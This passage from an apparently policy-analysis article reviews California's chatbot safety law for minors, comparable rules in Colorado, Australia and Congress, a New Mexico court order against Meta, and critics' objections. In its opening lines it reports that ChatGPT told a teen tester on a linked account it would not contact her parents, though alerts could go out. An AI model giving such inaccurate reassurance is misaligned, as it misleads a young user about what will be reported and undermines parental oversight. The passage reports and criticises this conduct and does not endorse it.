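The disclosure rule should also discourage replies like the one ChatGPT gave a tester on a linked account, when it assured her that it wouldn't contact her parents. Telling teens about the alerts upfront may make more of them avoid the linked account, but it is better than letting them find out only after an alert goes out.

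Referrals need to be more reliable for this remedy to work. The Youth AI Safety Institute looked at replies to prompts about depression that clinicians judged serious enough for crisis help. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% before ChatGPT for Teens to 3% after it. For psychosis, it fell from 64% to 32%. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although clinicians judged that none of them needed one. Teenagers who see a hotline number under every answer may stop reading it.

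### Rules elsewhere

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so it avoids the dispute in California over what counts as a companion chatbot. Colorado's draft rules suggest that largely the same methods will satisfy both laws.

Australia focuses more on content. Its online safety codes have covered AI companions since March 2026 and require companies to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors, with age checks for riskier services. These protections don't depend on a parent linking their account to the teenager's.

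US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require everyone to have an age-verified account to use a chatbot. That would end logged-out use for adults as well as teenagers. Newsom has also pushed for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*.

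A New Mexico case has tested how far a judge can go without a new law. Before the second stage of its case against Meta, the state wanted the court to make the company link every minor's account to a guardian's (Fortune, 2026). Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 (PPC Land, *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, 2026). The reported measures, which he ordered for the next five years, include monthly limits on teens' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications and safeguards for AI chatbots, but not compulsory linking (Fox Business, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, 2026). Meta plans to appeal.

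The judge told Meta to improve its age estimation but concluded that he couldn't order it to ask children for personal data or track them passively, even to check their ages. KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, reports that he based that conclusion on a 1998 federal law on children's privacy and left further rules to lawmakers and the executive. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the ruling misapplied the law and that he would propose legislation.

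The same dispute could arise in California. Adam's Law doesn't require a company to do anything that violates federal law, so a company might argue that the 1998 law prevents it from checking the ages of children under 13.

### What do critics want changed?

Privacy advocates object to asking people's ages at all. In *A.B. 1856*, the EFF's letter withdrawing its opposition, Alajaji (2026) still argues that "no one should have to provide or verify their age to access the internet". An age bracket reveals much less than an ID, and California's law bars companies from sharing the signal for unrelated purposes. But every app developer still learns from the signal that a child is using the device.

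The EFF's success in keeping browsers out of the signal system may also reduce privacy. Under Adam's Law, companies that have no signal must follow the attorney general's standard, so people who use a chatbot in a browser may have to scan their face or show an ID. A signal from the browser would have been less intrusive. But the EFF was considering every website, and most won't need to check anyone's age under Adam's Law.

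Oakland Privacy, another advocacy group, wanted the law to protect all users instead of only children, which would make age checks largely unnecessary. Protecting everyone makes good sense for crisis referrals and bans on manipulative design, but a two-hour limit makes much less sense for adults.

TechNet also objected to the time limits, arguing that one hour per session and two hours per day might suit some products but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. A parent with a linked account can raise the limits, which answers the objection for many families but doesn't help a student whose parent won't link. Lawmakers could have allowed 16- and 17-year-olds more time for study.

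Startups complained about the cost of audits. Perhaps in response, the final law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. Larger companies must have their first audit by 2029. The exemption will cover many small companion apps, including the kind that tried to attract Character.AI's teenage users. These apps must follow the law's other rules, but for several years no independent auditor has to check whether they do.

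Other groups thought the bill too weak. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CFT, a union of teachers and school staff, wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Parent Collective wanted lawmakers to add parts of a chatbot bill recently passed in New York. The final text requires reasonable measures to prevent simulated romance, claims of a special relationship and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It doesn't ban friendliness, which would be hard to separate from ordinary politeness.

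Critics also distrusted OpenAI's role in writing the rules. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Children Now, another children's group, said the measure had numerous loopholes. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put it on hold and later supported Adam's Law. In its statement of support, quoted in Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, OpenAI stressed keeping teenagers' access to tools that help them learn.

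Common Sense Media now wants OpenAI to go further than the law. In October 2026, its Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer them a safe experience.

Pausing the marketing is a reasonable request while the alerts remain unreliable, because parents may link accounts and trust the alerts. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT is more doubtful. OpenAI would have to identify them with the same age prediction that missed the institute's test accounts, and any teenagers it missed would get the adult version. Others could move to apps with weaker safeguards. Fixing the alerts, including the time of the conversation in each one and naming a crisis line more consistently would help the teenagers who already use ChatGPT.
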